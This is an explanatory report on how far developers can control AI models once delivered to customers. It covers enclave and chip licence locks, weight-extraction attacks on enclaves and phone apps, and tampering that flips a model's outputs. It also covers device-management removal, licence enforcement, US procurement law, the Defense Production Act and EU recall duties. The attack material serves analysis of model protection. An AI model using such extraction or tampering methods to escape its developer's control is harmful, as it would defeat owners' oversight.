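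Such locks also could not easily enforce the two bans in Anthropic's policy for Claude Gov. Wang and colleagues advise treating closely related tasks, such as writing Python and writing Java, as one task. Foreign and domestic surveillance are probably even harder to separate, since the model uses the same skills for both.

### Hiding a few layers in an enclave

*A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes putting a small part of the model in an enclave and leaving the rest readable. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Because most layers are readable, a hospital or ministry can train them further on its own data. But the model works only while the enclave runs the few layers inside it, so an expiring licence on those layers could stop the whole model.

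The danger is that the customer trains substitutes for the hidden layers by using the model's own answers as examples. Huang and colleagues tested this in *Position* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, with about 51,000 examples. For each copy they calculated its score on standard tests as a percentage of the original model's score, then averaged the results. These are the figures for Llama2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta:

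| Layers hidden in the enclave | Copy's score, as a share of the original's |
|---|---|
| Only the last layer | 77.9% |
| A few early layers | 21.9% |
| All layers | 22.8% |

Hiding a few early layers therefore protected the model about as well as hiding everything. Those layers make up 2.5% of the model according to the paper's table of results, or 1.25% according to its text. Even the 21.9% probably overstates what the copy could do, because guessing earns points on some of the tests, which offer only a few possible answers. The copy scored almost nothing on coding and mathematics.

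Early layers matter more because an error there passes through all the layers that follow. Huang and colleagues proved that, in an idealised, infinitely deep model, wrongly reconstructing a layer before a certain point ruins the output.

The experiment is weaker evidence about a government customer. An agency that used the model every day for years could collect far more than 51,000 examples, and a larger set might produce a better copy. The researchers also studied only copying and did not test whether a developer could revoke the model.

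One reason for hiding only a few layers was that putting a whole model in an enclave would add too much overhead, but the 1–3% loss that Asad and Grunseid measured has largely removed that reason. The other reason, that customers may want to adapt the model, still holds. After further training on legal tasks, Llama2-70B did 10% better with a few layers hidden than with all of them hidden.

Other researchers leave most of the weights outside the enclave but disguise them mathematically. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) reports that earlier schemes of this kind are weaker than their designers believed. SecNeuron and the partial enclave are research designs that their creators tested on open-weight models, and a government could not buy either as a finished product.

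### Licences built into the chip

A licence could apply to the chip instead of the model. The chip would be licensed for a certain period or amount of computing, and would stop or slow down once the licence ran out. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting access to models, cites a 2024 working paper on hardware controls by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation. They looked for technical features that could exempt some advanced chips from US export controls, presumably because a government might worry less about chips it could still restrict after the sale.

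The chip maker or a government would probably issue these licences, rather than the model's developer. An expired licence would stop every model on the chip, including other companies' models and any the customer had trained. Anthropic, for example, would have no reason to want that power over a hospital, which could reasonably refuse to grant it. The licences would also do little to control a model whose weights the customer could read, since the customer could move the weights to older chips that need no licence.

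NVIDIA already has a limited power to keep models in enclaves from starting. Under its confidential computing terms, it may revoke the service's output, and a verifier that follows its design rejects a machine whose supporting certificates NVIDIA has revoked. The locked model would then not start, though the chip would still run other software. A customer that accepts a locked model therefore depends on the chip maker as well as the developer.

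### When the customer owns the machine

All of these locks run on equipment the customer has. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the company's design does not protect against physical attacks or side channels (indirect leaks of information from a working machine). Researchers have defeated several enclaves. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes security weaknesses that its authors reported to NVIDIA.

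Manufacturers can fix some flaws, and attestation helps get the fixes installed, because a developer can refuse to renew the licence of a machine with outdated firmware. But a customer such as a government can keep its own server in a laboratory and work on it for years, whereas a thief in a cloud company's data centre may have only a few minutes. The customer only has to extract the weights once, because a readable copy works without a key or a licence, and the developer can't recall it or find out how many more copies exist.

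Whether the lock would hold depends on the customer. A hospital has no laboratory for attacking processors and would take a serious legal risk by trying, so the lock would probably hold. A large state with its own intelligence agencies might well break it. Even then, the lock would have some value, because someone would have to order an attack to keep the model running after the licence expired, rather than just neglect to turn it off.

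### Why an armed force may refuse

If Claude Gov had carried an expiring licence, Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable it during a military operation would have been partly right. The company could have set a date for Claude to stop, though not the exact moment, and the Department would have had to plan its operations around that date.

An enemy could use the same mechanism to switch off the model without breaking into the classified network, by cutting the connection to the licence server or stopping the courier and waiting for the licence to expire. A long licence reduces this danger but also removes most of the benefit to the developer.

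An enclave also makes the model harder to inspect, because the developer builds the software inside it and the customer's administrators can't log in. According to NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, they can restart or replace the virtual machine in an emergency, but they do not receive unencrypted keys. If they change a component that attestation covers, the key server withholds the key until someone has reviewed and approved the change. An urgent security patch could therefore leave the Department waiting for its supplier.

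Enclaves do not protect against the corrupted version of Claude that the government's lawyers warned about. NVIDIA says its design does not cover malicious software supplied by the developer. Attestation proves that the machine is running the software the developer approved, which does little to reassure a customer that distrusts the developer. The Department could still test the model by sending it prompts, but it could no longer examine the weights.

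A military might accept encryption without an expiring licence. It would run the key server itself and keep a permanent key there, so a thief who stole the disks could not read the weights. The developer would be well protected against outsiders but could not cut off the military's access.

The two sides could also agree on an emergency key that would unlock the model for a fixed number of days without the developer's approval. The key could sit in a safe at the base, with a seal that shows if anyone has opened it. This would protect the force if the connection broke or the supplier went bankrupt, but it would also let commanders keep using the model for those days after the developer had refused to renew the licence. The developer would then have only the broken seal as evidence.

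## What control remains over models on phones, laptops and field equipment?

A ministry's phones and laptops are harder to keep track of than a server, because there may be thousands of them and staff carry them home. Most still go online every day and install updates from Apple, Google or Microsoft, so these companies may have more control over a model on a phone than Anthropic had over Claude on a classified network. A developer that ships a model inside an ordinary app usually has less control than these companies, and it has the least over equipment that spends months offline, such as a drone or a field computer.

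| | Supplied with the operating system or browser | Inside an app | On field equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model arrives | With the system, or as an automatic download | With the app, or as a download the app makes | A technician loads it |
| How a new version replaces it | System or background update | Usually an app update | At the base, or over a data link |
| What usage data returns | Normally not the prompts | Whatever the app's maker collects | Nothing until someone collects the logs |
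| Who can disable it | The platform owner, and often the device manager | The app's maker, if it built in a check; the device manager, by removing the app | Whoever has the equipment |

### Models that come with the system

Apple builds a language model into its operating systems, and other companies' apps can use it. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* lists new versions in February and June 2026. Both times, the model changes when a person updates the operating system, so someone who puts off the update keeps the old model. App makers have less choice. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* advises them to record the old model's answers, because Apple includes the older model only in its beta programme. Apple says app makers who have trained an adapter for its model must train another for each range of system versions.

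A company that helped build a model may not control the device it runs on. Apple confirmed in June 2026 that it had developed its next models with Google, according to eWeek's *10 Biggest Apple WWDC 2026 Announcements*. Google would presumably have to go through Apple to change or withdraw such a model on people's iPhones.

On Android, a system service called AICore manages Gemini Nano, Google's small model for mobile devices, and updates it in the background. Google's *About Android AICore* says the phone keeps the old version for up to three days so it can switch back at once if the new one fails.

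Google's Chrome browser can also run Gemini Nano on a laptop. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome downloads the model when a web application first uses a feature that needs it. Chrome checks for a new version of the model each time the browser starts and switches to it without a restart. It also deletes the model if the disk is nearly full, if an organisation's policy disables the feature, or if the user has gone 30 days without meeting Google's conditions for having the model. The deletion can happen even while the model is answering a prompt.

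Chrome can therefore already stop a running model on a user's machine. Google presents this as routine maintenance and does not describe using it to cut off a particular customer. But a company that can replace a model in the background could presumably also remove it, at least from devices that go online.

The same companies learn much less about how people use these models than they would from hosted ones. Google says that personal data in tasks such as summarising notes never leaves the phone, and that AICore has no direct internet access and downloads files through a separate open-source program. That program can also send information from the phone, and *Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022) describes how Android features can use it to contribute to the training of shared models. Google still could not search everyone's prompts for signs of an attack, as Anthropic can with its own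 logs.

### The customer's own off switch

Many organisations run device management software on their phones and laptops. An administrator changes a setting on the organisation's server, and each device applies it the next time it connects. Because this does not involve the model's developer, a government department can block or delete a model that the developer cannot reach, even if the developer has gone bankrupt. This also works inside a closed network if the management server is on that network.

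Microsoft's Edge browser has a setting that lets administrators forbid the local model. Edge then stops downloading the model and deletes any existing copy, without a restart, according to Microsoft's *Settings for GenAI local foundational model*. The setting works on Windows, macOS and Android, but not on iPhones. Chrome has an equivalent setting, and a US defence security guide republished by STIG Viewer (2025) tells administrators to check that Chrome is set not to download its model.

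Apple's *IntelligenceSettings* lets an organisation turn off AI features such as writing tools and email summaries on supervised devices, which are those it has set up for close control. Apple publishes a longer list of switches for its own management service, but no switch in either list deletes the model. An organisation also cannot allow only the features that run on the device, as an Apple product manager confirmed in *Apple Intelligence Management*, a discussion on Apple's developer forum. It has to turn off the features that may use outside servers one by one. Personal phones that staff use for work are harder to control. When Apple's AI features first appeared, Microsoft said that its management product, Intune, had no device-level controls for them on personal iPhones and iPads, and Apple's newer settings still require supervision.

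Microsoft includes a language model called Phi Silica on some recent Windows laptops. Microsoft's *Windows Copilot+ AI components* describes it as part of the operating system, although it gets its own updates. It is unclear whether customers can delete it. In June 2026, Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 is finally getting an uninstall button for AI models* reported an "Uninstall" button for Phi Silica. But in August, Notebookcheck's *Windows 11 ships nine AI components, you can delete one* found that users could remove only the image generator, so the button may have belonged to a test version. *Enable or Disable Apps Access to Generative AI in Windows 11* explains how administrators can stop apps from using Windows' generative AI, but doing so leaves the model on the disk.

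The customer depends on the platform owner to provide an off switch, which may come with conditions. In April 2026 Microsoft introduced a policy for removing its Copilot app, an assistant that relies on hosted models. Microsoft's *New IT admin policy* (2026) states that the policy works only if the organisation also has Microsoft 365 Copilot, the user did not install the app personally, and nobody has opened it in the last 28 days. A ministry therefore could not rely on the policy to remove the app from every laptop immediately. As a last resort, an administrator can usually erase the whole device, but this also deletes everything else on it.

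### Models inside apps

An app's maker can include a model in the app, so people get both from the app store, or have the app download the model later. The app may send its maker every prompt or nothing at all, depending on its design.

The maker can also have the app check with a server before loading the model and refuse to load it if the maker has withdrawn permission. If the app has no such check, the maker can only publish a new version without the model and wait for people to install it. The app store can stop new downloads, and a department can uninstall the app from its managed devices.

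The maker of an app that uses Apple's shared model can control the app's prompts but can't change the model. Apple suggests that makers keep their prompts on a server, where they can change them without releasing a new version of the app. This could let a maker correct a feature quickly, but offline devices would keep using the prompts they had saved.

### How well do apps protect their models?

A check inside an app does little good if someone can take the model out and run it elsewhere. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 63,121 Android apps in categories likely to use image recognition, and found 403 with models in TensorFlow Lite, a common format for phones. Those apps contained 1,366 models, of which only 21 (about 1.5%) were encrypted. The researchers recovered all of the unencrypted models and about 90% of the encrypted ones.

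The true share of protected models could be higher, because the search relied partly on recognisable file names and would have missed disguised models. Most of the models were also small, at under 30 megabytes. A company that puts an expensive language model in its app has more to lose and may take more care to protect it.

Older figures are less extreme. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Sun and colleagues, which found that 41% of machine-learning apps did not protect their models at all and that models could be extracted from 66% of the apps that did. These are percentages of apps, whereas the newer figures are percentages of models, so comparing them can't show whether protection has got worse.

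Apple does not encrypt all of its own models either. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files and bundles, many of them duplicates, from several of Apple's operating systems and found readable weights in 368 (32%). These were specialised models for jobs such as filtering text messages and predicting when a phone will finish charging. Apple may see little reason to hide such models, so the figure is weak evidence about how it protects its language model.

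Models with readable weights are easy to copy, but encryption can make copying hard. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on phone models, concludes that stealing a model is "far from trivial" when its maker has used custom encryption or unusual software. The survey also discusses watermarks, hidden marks that identify a model's owner. *THEMIS* reports adding one to models in 327 of its 403 apps. A watermark may help a developer prove that a copy is stolen, but it doesn't stop the copy from working.

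### Equipment that stays offline

A computer small enough for a vehicle can now run a fairly capable language model. In *Viability and Performance of a Private LLM Server for SMBs*, Khalil, Heilles and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3, an open-weight Chinese model with 30 billion parameters, on a single consumer graphics card. It scored 83% on a test of general knowledge, while the best hosted models they tested scored 92%. A single user got about 192 tokens a second. With four users at once, each got about 47, which would still be fast enough for a small team reading the answers.

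A model with 30 billion weights can be compressed to about 25 gigabytes. A technician can copy it from a portable drive in minutes before the equipment leaves base, but sending it over a slow military radio link could take days, so the crew may keep the same version until the equipment returns. The logs also stay on the machine until then, so neither the developer nor headquarters can see how the crew has used the model.

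Nobody outside can stop a model on a disconnected machine unless the model has an expiring licence. OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War avoids this problem by keeping its models off field equipment.

### When equipment is lost or captured

In a contract dispute, the developer may want the model to stop while the customer wants to keep using it. If an enemy captures a field computer, both want the model to stop, but the captor will ignore the licence and any orders from the department. A remote erase command may never arrive, because the captor can keep the computer switched off or in a room that blocks radio signals.

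The department therefore has to protect the machine before it leaves. It can encrypt the storage and keep the key somewhere else, for example by having an operator enter it each time the machine starts. The department can hold the keys without giving the developer a way to shut off the model. The main drawback is that a crew that loses its key can't use the model, perhaps when it is most needed. Encryption also may not help if the machine is captured while it is running and unlocked.

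An enemy that captures a copy of an unmodified open-weight model gains almost nothing, since it could have downloaded the same file. A model that the department had trained on secret reports would be more valuable, because language models can memorise details from their training data, and Wang and colleagues warn that a user may be able to extract those details. Saved prompts might reveal even more, including where the crew was going and what it was looking for.

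Recovered equipment may also be unsafe to use. On a test device with its normal protections removed, Agyemang and colleagues changed 16 bytes of one Apple model's weights, and its answers flipped for seven of eight test inputs. A department that recovers a stolen computer should reload the model from a trusted copy, along with the rest of the software.

### Removing a model from 5,000 laptops

Suppose a ministry decides to remove Edge's local model from its 5,000 managed laptops, but 300 are offline because they are in storage, with travelling staff or missing. The figures are illustrative.

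The ministry's administrator sets the Edge policy to forbid the model, and each connected laptop picks up the policy when it next contacts the management server. Blocking a website at the firewall, as the Department of Homeland Security did with Anthropic's tools, would not help, because the model runs without a network. Omnissa's *Managing Apple Intelligence on macOS and iOS with Workspace ONE UEM* describes this step for Apple devices in one management product. The device confirms when it has applied the settings, and if the attempt fails, the server tries again at the next contact. In this example, the ministry's software works the same way, and 2% of the connected laptops fail to apply the policy at first.

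| Day | What happens | Laptops confirmed | Laptops remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,606 connected laptops apply the policy and 94 fail | 4,606 | 394 |
| 3 | The 94 succeed at a later attempt | 4,700 | 300 |
| 30 | 240 of the offline laptops have reconnected | 4,940 | 60 |
| 60 | Staff have found and connected 45 more | 4,985 | 15 |

A confirmation proves that a laptop has the new setting but not that the model has gone, so the ministry should also search the laptops for the model's files. It needs to apply the policy to new and repaired machines too, or Edge may download the model again. Apple's 2026 operating systems help with this, because a device restored from a backup enrols again and receives the organisation's current settings, 9to5Mac reports.

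The offline laptops can keep running the model for weeks. The ministry can ask their users to stop. When a laptop reconnects, the ministry can block its access to internal systems until the policy has taken effect.

With a different model, the ministry might have less control. It could stop apps from using Phi Silica, or turn off Apple's features on supervised Macs, but the weights could stay on every laptop. If staff had downloaded an open-weight model themselves, a script could delete the file from its usual folder but miss copies on portable drives.

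The ministry can cancel the 15 missing laptops' access to its network, but the model works without it, and the ministry can't tell whether anyone is using the model. This hardly matters for a browser's general-purpose model, which anyone can get by installing the browser. If the ministry had trained the model on confidential files, those 15 laptops could be a bigger problem than the other 4,985, unless it had encrypted their disks.

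## What can a developer enforce in law after it has handed over a model?

When a developer has no technical way to stop a delivered model, it has to rely on the licence and the courts. A judge can order a private company to stop using the model and fine it for disobeying. The US government buys on terms that protect it much better, and a developer that sues it can usually win money at most.

### Enforcing a licence against a private customer

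Suppose a hospital runs a developer's model in its own data centre and uses it in a way the licence forbids. Under a typical commercial licence, the developer sends a written notice describing the breach, and the hospital has a fixed time, often 30 days, to fix it. If it doesn't, the developer can terminate the licence, and the hospital must then stop using the model and delete it.

Deletion is harder to define for a model than for an ordinary program. The hospital may have backups, a compressed copy and a version it has trained further on its own records. A licence that mentions only "the software" leaves it unclear whether the hospital must delete that last version, which contains the hospital's work as well as the developer's. Many licences require a senior employee to certify the deletion in writing, which makes a false statement riskier for that person. OpenAI's terms for software on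 customers' machines require deletion but no certificate.

An audit clause lets the developer, or an accountant acting for it, inspect the customer's systems. Software companies mainly use such clauses to count installations and charge for the extra ones, and an auditor could count copies of a model much the same way. But an auditor would have to read the prompts to find a forbidden use, and a hospital has good reason to keep outsiders from reading prompts that may contain patients' records.

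If the hospital keeps running the model after termination, the developer can sue for breach of contract and perhaps for copyright infringement, since US courts have treated loading software into memory as copying it. The copyright claim is weaker while the licence is in force. In MDY v. Blizzard, a 2010 case about a program that played World of Warcraft automatically, a federal appeals court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term limits the scope of the licence and the breach involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. Using a model to read staff emails copies the weights no more than using it to draft discharge letters does. The law is also unsettled on whether copyright covers weights, because a training program sets the numbers rather than a person. A developer that has kept its weights secret can add a trade secret claim.

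The developer will usually want an injunction, a court order requiring the customer to stop using the model. Before granting one, a US court considers whether money could repair the harm, which side would suffer more and what the public interest requires. A hospital whose doctors rely on the model could argue that patients would suffer, and might at least get time to install a replacement. If the hospital ignored the order, the court could impose fines that grow until it complied. This is the closest the law comes to a remote shut-off, but the hospital's own staff would still have to turn the model off.

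Damages are a poor substitute, because contract damages compensate the developer for what it lost. If the hospital paid its fees but used the model for something forbidden, the developer may have lost nothing that a court can measure. Copyright law allows statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement if the developer registered its copyright in time, but a large hospital group could afford that.

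### Proving a breach without logs

The developer of a hosted model can show the court the prompts. For a delivered model, the customer has the evidence.

A lawsuit would give the developer access to the hospital's records through discovery, the stage when each side must hand over relevant documents. To reach discovery in a US federal court, the developer needs enough specific facts to make the breach plausible. The hospital may also have deleted its logs by then. A court can penalise a company for destroying records once the company expects a lawsuit, but normally not for deleting them on a routine 30-day schedule before anyone complained.

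A developer can more easily prove that a customer used a model after termination than that the customer used it for a forbidden purpose. Once the licence has ended, the developer only has to show that the model is still running. This gives the developer a reason to terminate early. But if a court later finds that the customer did not breach the contract, the developer has itself breached it by terminating, and may owe the customer the cost of switching to another model.

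### Why the US government is a different customer

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys products and services for many federal agencies. When it buys commercial software, its standard terms change the supplier's licence. Under GSA's *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (effective June 13, 2026), a supplier may not "unilaterally revoke, terminate or suspend any rights granted to the Government" except as the contract allows. A supplier that believes an agency has broken the licence must seek a remedy under the Contract Disputes Act or another federal statute, and the contract's Disputes clause requires it to keep performing in the meantime.

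The same terms change several other parts of a typical licence:

| What the developer's licence may provide | What an agency buying on GSA's terms gets |
|---|---|
| Disputes go to arbitration or a court in the developer's home state | Federal law and federal procedures apply, with binding arbitration only if agency guidance specifically authorises it |
| The developer can seek an injunction | A court can grant one against the government only where a statute explicitly provides for it |
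| The developer can change its usage policy | A change that affects the government's rights needs both sides' agreement |
| The developer can audit the customer | The developer pays for the audit, and the agency owes no disputed charge until the dispute process ends |
| The licence renews automatically | It renews only with the government's express consent |

A developer can't easily negotiate changes to these rules. GSA's *Subpart 512.3* tells contracting officers, the officials who sign and manage contracts, that the paragraph containing the rules "shall not be tailored". A rule published in the Federal Register (2018) clarified that the paragraph overrides the supplier's own agreement. The exception for what "this contract" allows might still preserve a right to suspend if that right is written into the schedule, which lists what the government is buying and ranks above the paragraph.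 The same right in the developer's licence would not survive.

The duty to continue performing limits how a developer can revoke access to a model it has delivered. The developer can't end the licence on its own authority. If it has put the model in a secure enclave, letting the agency's digital licence expire during a dispute would probably count as a forbidden suspension. It can decline to supply a new version if the contract covers only one, but if the contract promises new versions, it has to keep delivering them even to an agency that it thinks is misusing the old one.

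The dispute starts with a claim to the contracting officer, who works for the agency. The developer can ask for money or for an interpretation of the contract, such as a decision that the usage policy forbids what the agency is doing. If it loses, it can appeal to a board of contract appeals or the US Court of Federal Claims, where a case can take years.

Secrecy makes the claim even harder to win. The government can refuse to produce evidence that would reveal state secrets. In General Dynamics v. United States (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court granted neither side relief because secrecy had made part of the case impossible to try. A developer with no logs of its own would probably get no remedy.

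GSA's terms do not cover every federal purchase. The Department of War has its own procurement rules and can use "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most standard procurement rules and can set their own terms for disputes. That may be how OpenAI got the right to terminate its agreement with the Department for breach. GSA has also drafted a clause specifically for AI.

### Compensation instead of an injunction

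The developer can decline to renew a fixed-term licence. If the agency kept using the model anyway, another statute, 28 U.S.C. 1498, would limit the developer's remedies. When the government infringes a copyright or uses a patented invention without permission, the owner can generally only sue it in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". The statute also protects contractors that act for the government with its authorisation or consent, so the developer could not get a copyright injunction against AWS or Palantir instead. The government can therefore keep using the work and pay an amount that a court sets later. The statute does not apply to claims that arise in a foreign country.

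A developer that proves infringement may recover little money. Bitmanagement, a German company, supplied the US Navy with 3D-graphics software through a reseller, and the Navy installed it on hundreds of thousands of computers without tracking its use as required. Bitmanagement sued for $596 million and proved infringement, but it received $154,400 because the court based the award largely on how many people had actually used the program. An appeals court upheld that sum in 2025. A developer without logs would also struggle to prove how much an agency had used its model.

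Section 1498 does not cover trade secrets. A developer could argue under the Fifth Amendment that its secret weights are private property and that the government has taken them, but the usual remedy for that claim is also compensation.

### The Defense Production Act

A developer that refuses to supply the government at all may face action under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains the powers that Hegseth was probably threatening to use when he met Amodei in February 2026. Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit case over its exclusion from the Department's supply chain.

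The president can put the government's orders ahead of other customers', and agencies routinely do this. He can also require a company to accept and perform a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defence. The government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, so courts have had little chance to define its limits.

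How far these powers would have reached depends on what Hegseth wanted. If he wanted the same Claude without the two contractual bans, the government could argue that it was ordering an existing product on different terms, and Anthropic could reply that it sells no such product. Federal regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override both exceptions. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government here.

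A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in refusals would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the Defense Production Act does not clearly authorise the government to order one. Rozenshtein compares this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused because Congress had not granted that power. The government would have a stronger case than the FBI did, because the Act does grant a power to compel. But forced retraining might violate the First Amendment, if courts treat a developer's training choices as expression.

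The bans were only contractual for the copy of Claude already on the Department's systems, so an order could have legally allowed the Department to ignore them. An order could also have covered the next version, which the Department could get only from Anthropic. The threat of an order therefore suggests that having a working copy did not give the Department everything it wanted.

The threat proves little about what the Act allows, because no court considered an order. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim condemned the threat, and Warren said Congress had not passed the Act as a tool "to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Rozenshtein pointed out that the threat might work without an order if it frightened the company enough. Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms anyway, and by February 27 the administration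 had apparently dropped the idea in favour of the supply chain designation, Lawfare reported. That day, President Trump wrote that Anthropic would face "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out, but he did not name a law.

Most of the powers in the Defense Production Act are temporary. A stopgap bill moves their expiry from September 30 to December 11, 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The president signed it in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A separate bill would extend the Act by five years but add conditions on the powers to prioritise and allocate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

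A lapse in the Defense Production Act might not release a developer already under an order. The law firm Haynes Boone's note on an earlier lapse, *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, says that agencies could not issue new priority contracts but could arguably still place new priority orders under existing contracts.

### When a contractor stands between developer and agency

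Anthropic often supplied Claude to the Department through other companies. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, it was the Department's "platform partners" that agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. Michael's memorandum likewise described the terms as part of Anthropic's contract with "our Prime contractor".

In general, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so Anthropic's clearest claim would be against the partner. If the partner put the same bans in its contract with the agency, it could bring a claim against the agency, perhaps on Anthropic's behalf, but few contractors would want to sue their largest customer over another company's principles. If the partner instead promised the agency any lawful use, the partner, not the agency, is in breach when the agency uses the model for surveillance.

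The partner could also attach the developer's licence to its government contract. GSA's terms would then bind the agency to that licence as the end user, but with all of GSA's changes. The developer would probably still need the partner to bring the claim, because the Contract Disputes Act covers claims by companies that contract directly with the government.

The developer can threaten to end its contract with the partner. But the partner is obliged to keep performing for the agency, so it can't simply remove the model. If the developer sought an injunction, the court would have to consider the effect on the agency's work. Even asking a partner about compliance can hurt the developer. In a memorandum, Michael held an executive's questions to a software vendor against Anthropic.

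An agency can more easily use the same chain of contracts against the developer. After the president's order in February, State Department staff received internal instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor).

### Terminating an open-weight licence

Open-weight licences vary a good deal. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, describes a move towards customised terms. These may restrict commercial use, forbid certain applications or bar customers from using the model to train a competitor.

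Many open-weight models come under the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence. Apache 2.0 grants an irrevocable copyright licence, although a user who sues over patents in the work can lose the patent licence. MIT has no termination clause. Neither restricts what people use the model for, so the developer cannot use either licence to stop an army from running the model in a weapon.

Other developers kept a right to terminate the licence. Meta can end its licences for Llama models if a user breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the model. Google's terms for Gemma 3 are similar, and also reserve a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but Google cannot remotely restrict a model on someone else's isolated server.

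Terminating a licence affects one user at a time, and the developer has to know who that user is. A large company with lawyers would probably comply, if only because customers and investors might ask about its licences. An anonymous user can ignore the notice, or delete the file and download it again from another site. The developer can also ask websites to take copies down. Meta did this after someone leaked its first LLaMA model in 2023, but copies continued to circulate. A developer can put its next model under stricter terms, but those terms don't apply to the old one.

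### One breach, three customers

Suppose a hospital, a US agency and a foreign ministry each run the same closed model on isolated machines. The licence bans using the model to monitor people's private communications, gives customers 30 days to correct a breach, and requires them to delete the model after termination. Each customer uses the model to search its employees' messages and find out who spoke to a journalist. A newspaper reports all three cases, and the developer sends each customer a notice of breach.

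The hospital has the most to lose. The article gives the developer enough detail to start a lawsuit, and in discovery the developer could obtain the logs and question the hospital's IT staff under oath. The hospital's lawyers would probably advise it to stop the monitoring within the 30 days and keep the model. If the hospital refused to stop, the developer could terminate the agreement and would then only have to prove that the model was still running.

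The agency, which bought its licence on GSA's terms, replies that the monitoring is lawful. The developer can't terminate the licence and must continue any support it has promised. It asks the contracting officer to rule that the monitoring breaks the licence, and appeals when the officer rules against it. It might win a year or two later, but it would have little financial loss to claim. By then the licence may have run out, and the developer can refuse to renew it unless the government uses the Defense Production Act to demand a new contract. If the agency kept running the model after the licence ran out, the developer could sue for compensation.

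The developer can terminate the ministry's licence after 30 days, because GSA's terms don't apply and most foreign governments have no power to compel an American company to supply them. Making the ministry comply is harder. States are generally immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts, although the US and many others make exceptions for commercial contracts and agreements to arbitrate. If the contract provides for arbitration, the arbitrators could order the ministry to stop using the model and pay damages. More than 170 countries have agreed to enforce foreign arbitration awards, so the developer might collect the money from the state's commercial property abroad, though it usually couldn't seize embassies or military equipment. Only the ministry's own courts or government could make its staff delete the model. Withholding the next version would probably work better, and the developer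 is free to do that as soon as the contract ends.

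## Who must fix or recall a faulty model that the developer cannot reach?

When a delivered model turns out to be dangerous, the developer is usually the only one who can correct it, but only the customer can install the correction or turn the model off. Under the EU's AI Act, the supplier must warn customers and correct the fault, and the customer must stop using the system. Most of these duties do not apply until December 2027, and none of them cover purely military use. The United States has no general law on recalling AI models.

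### What counts as a recall

A company can recall a product without having customers send it back. In 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to change their driver-assistance software, and sent the change over the air.

The AI Act's definition is similarly broad. The European Commission's *Article 3*, part of its online edition of the Act, defines a recall as "any measure aiming to achieve" the return of a system, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. Withdrawal means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain off the market. A developer that removes a faulty version from its download page has withdrawn it, but the copies already in hospitals need a recall. "Corrective action" covers both, and the European Commission's *Article 20* adds the options of disabling the system or changing it to comply with the Act.

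A letter telling a hospital to turn off its model could count as a recall even if the hospital ignored it, because a recall only has to aim at a result, not achieve it. However, Article 20 requires whatever corrective action is "necessary", and a regulator might decide that one unanswered letter was not enough. The Act requires high-risk systems to let the person overseeing them interrupt them, which gives the customer an off switch, but it does not require the developer to have a remote one.

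### What the provider and the deployer must do

Under the Act, the provider is the company that markets a system under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The provider is not always the model's developer. For example, a contractor that builds a system for sorting emergency patients around another company's model is the system's provider, and must correct faults in that model even though it may be unable to retrain it.

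These duties cover only high-risk systems. Examples include systems that sort emergency patients or screen job applicants, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A tool that drafts notes for a doctor to check may not count as high-risk.

A provider must collect and review information on how its system performs after sale. If the system runs on a hospital's isolated machines, most of that information has to come from the hospital. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months of logs would have covered most of the misbehaviour that Anthropic found late in its own records, but not the oldest case.

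If the hospital has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider first. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights.

The provider then has to report the incident to the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* allows up to 15 days in most cases, 10 after a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The period starts, "where applicable", when the deployer becomes aware of the incident. Under the 15-day limit, a hospital that waited nine days before calling the provider could leave it only six days to report, though the provider may send an incomplete report first.

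Before telling the authorities about an incident, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. An isolated copy helps because it stays as it was during the incident until someone replaces it.

### Which rules apply now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of these duties in July 2026.

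| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Commission enforcement against developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 |
| Reporting of serious incidents with high-risk systems | August 2, 2026, but probably without practical effect yet |
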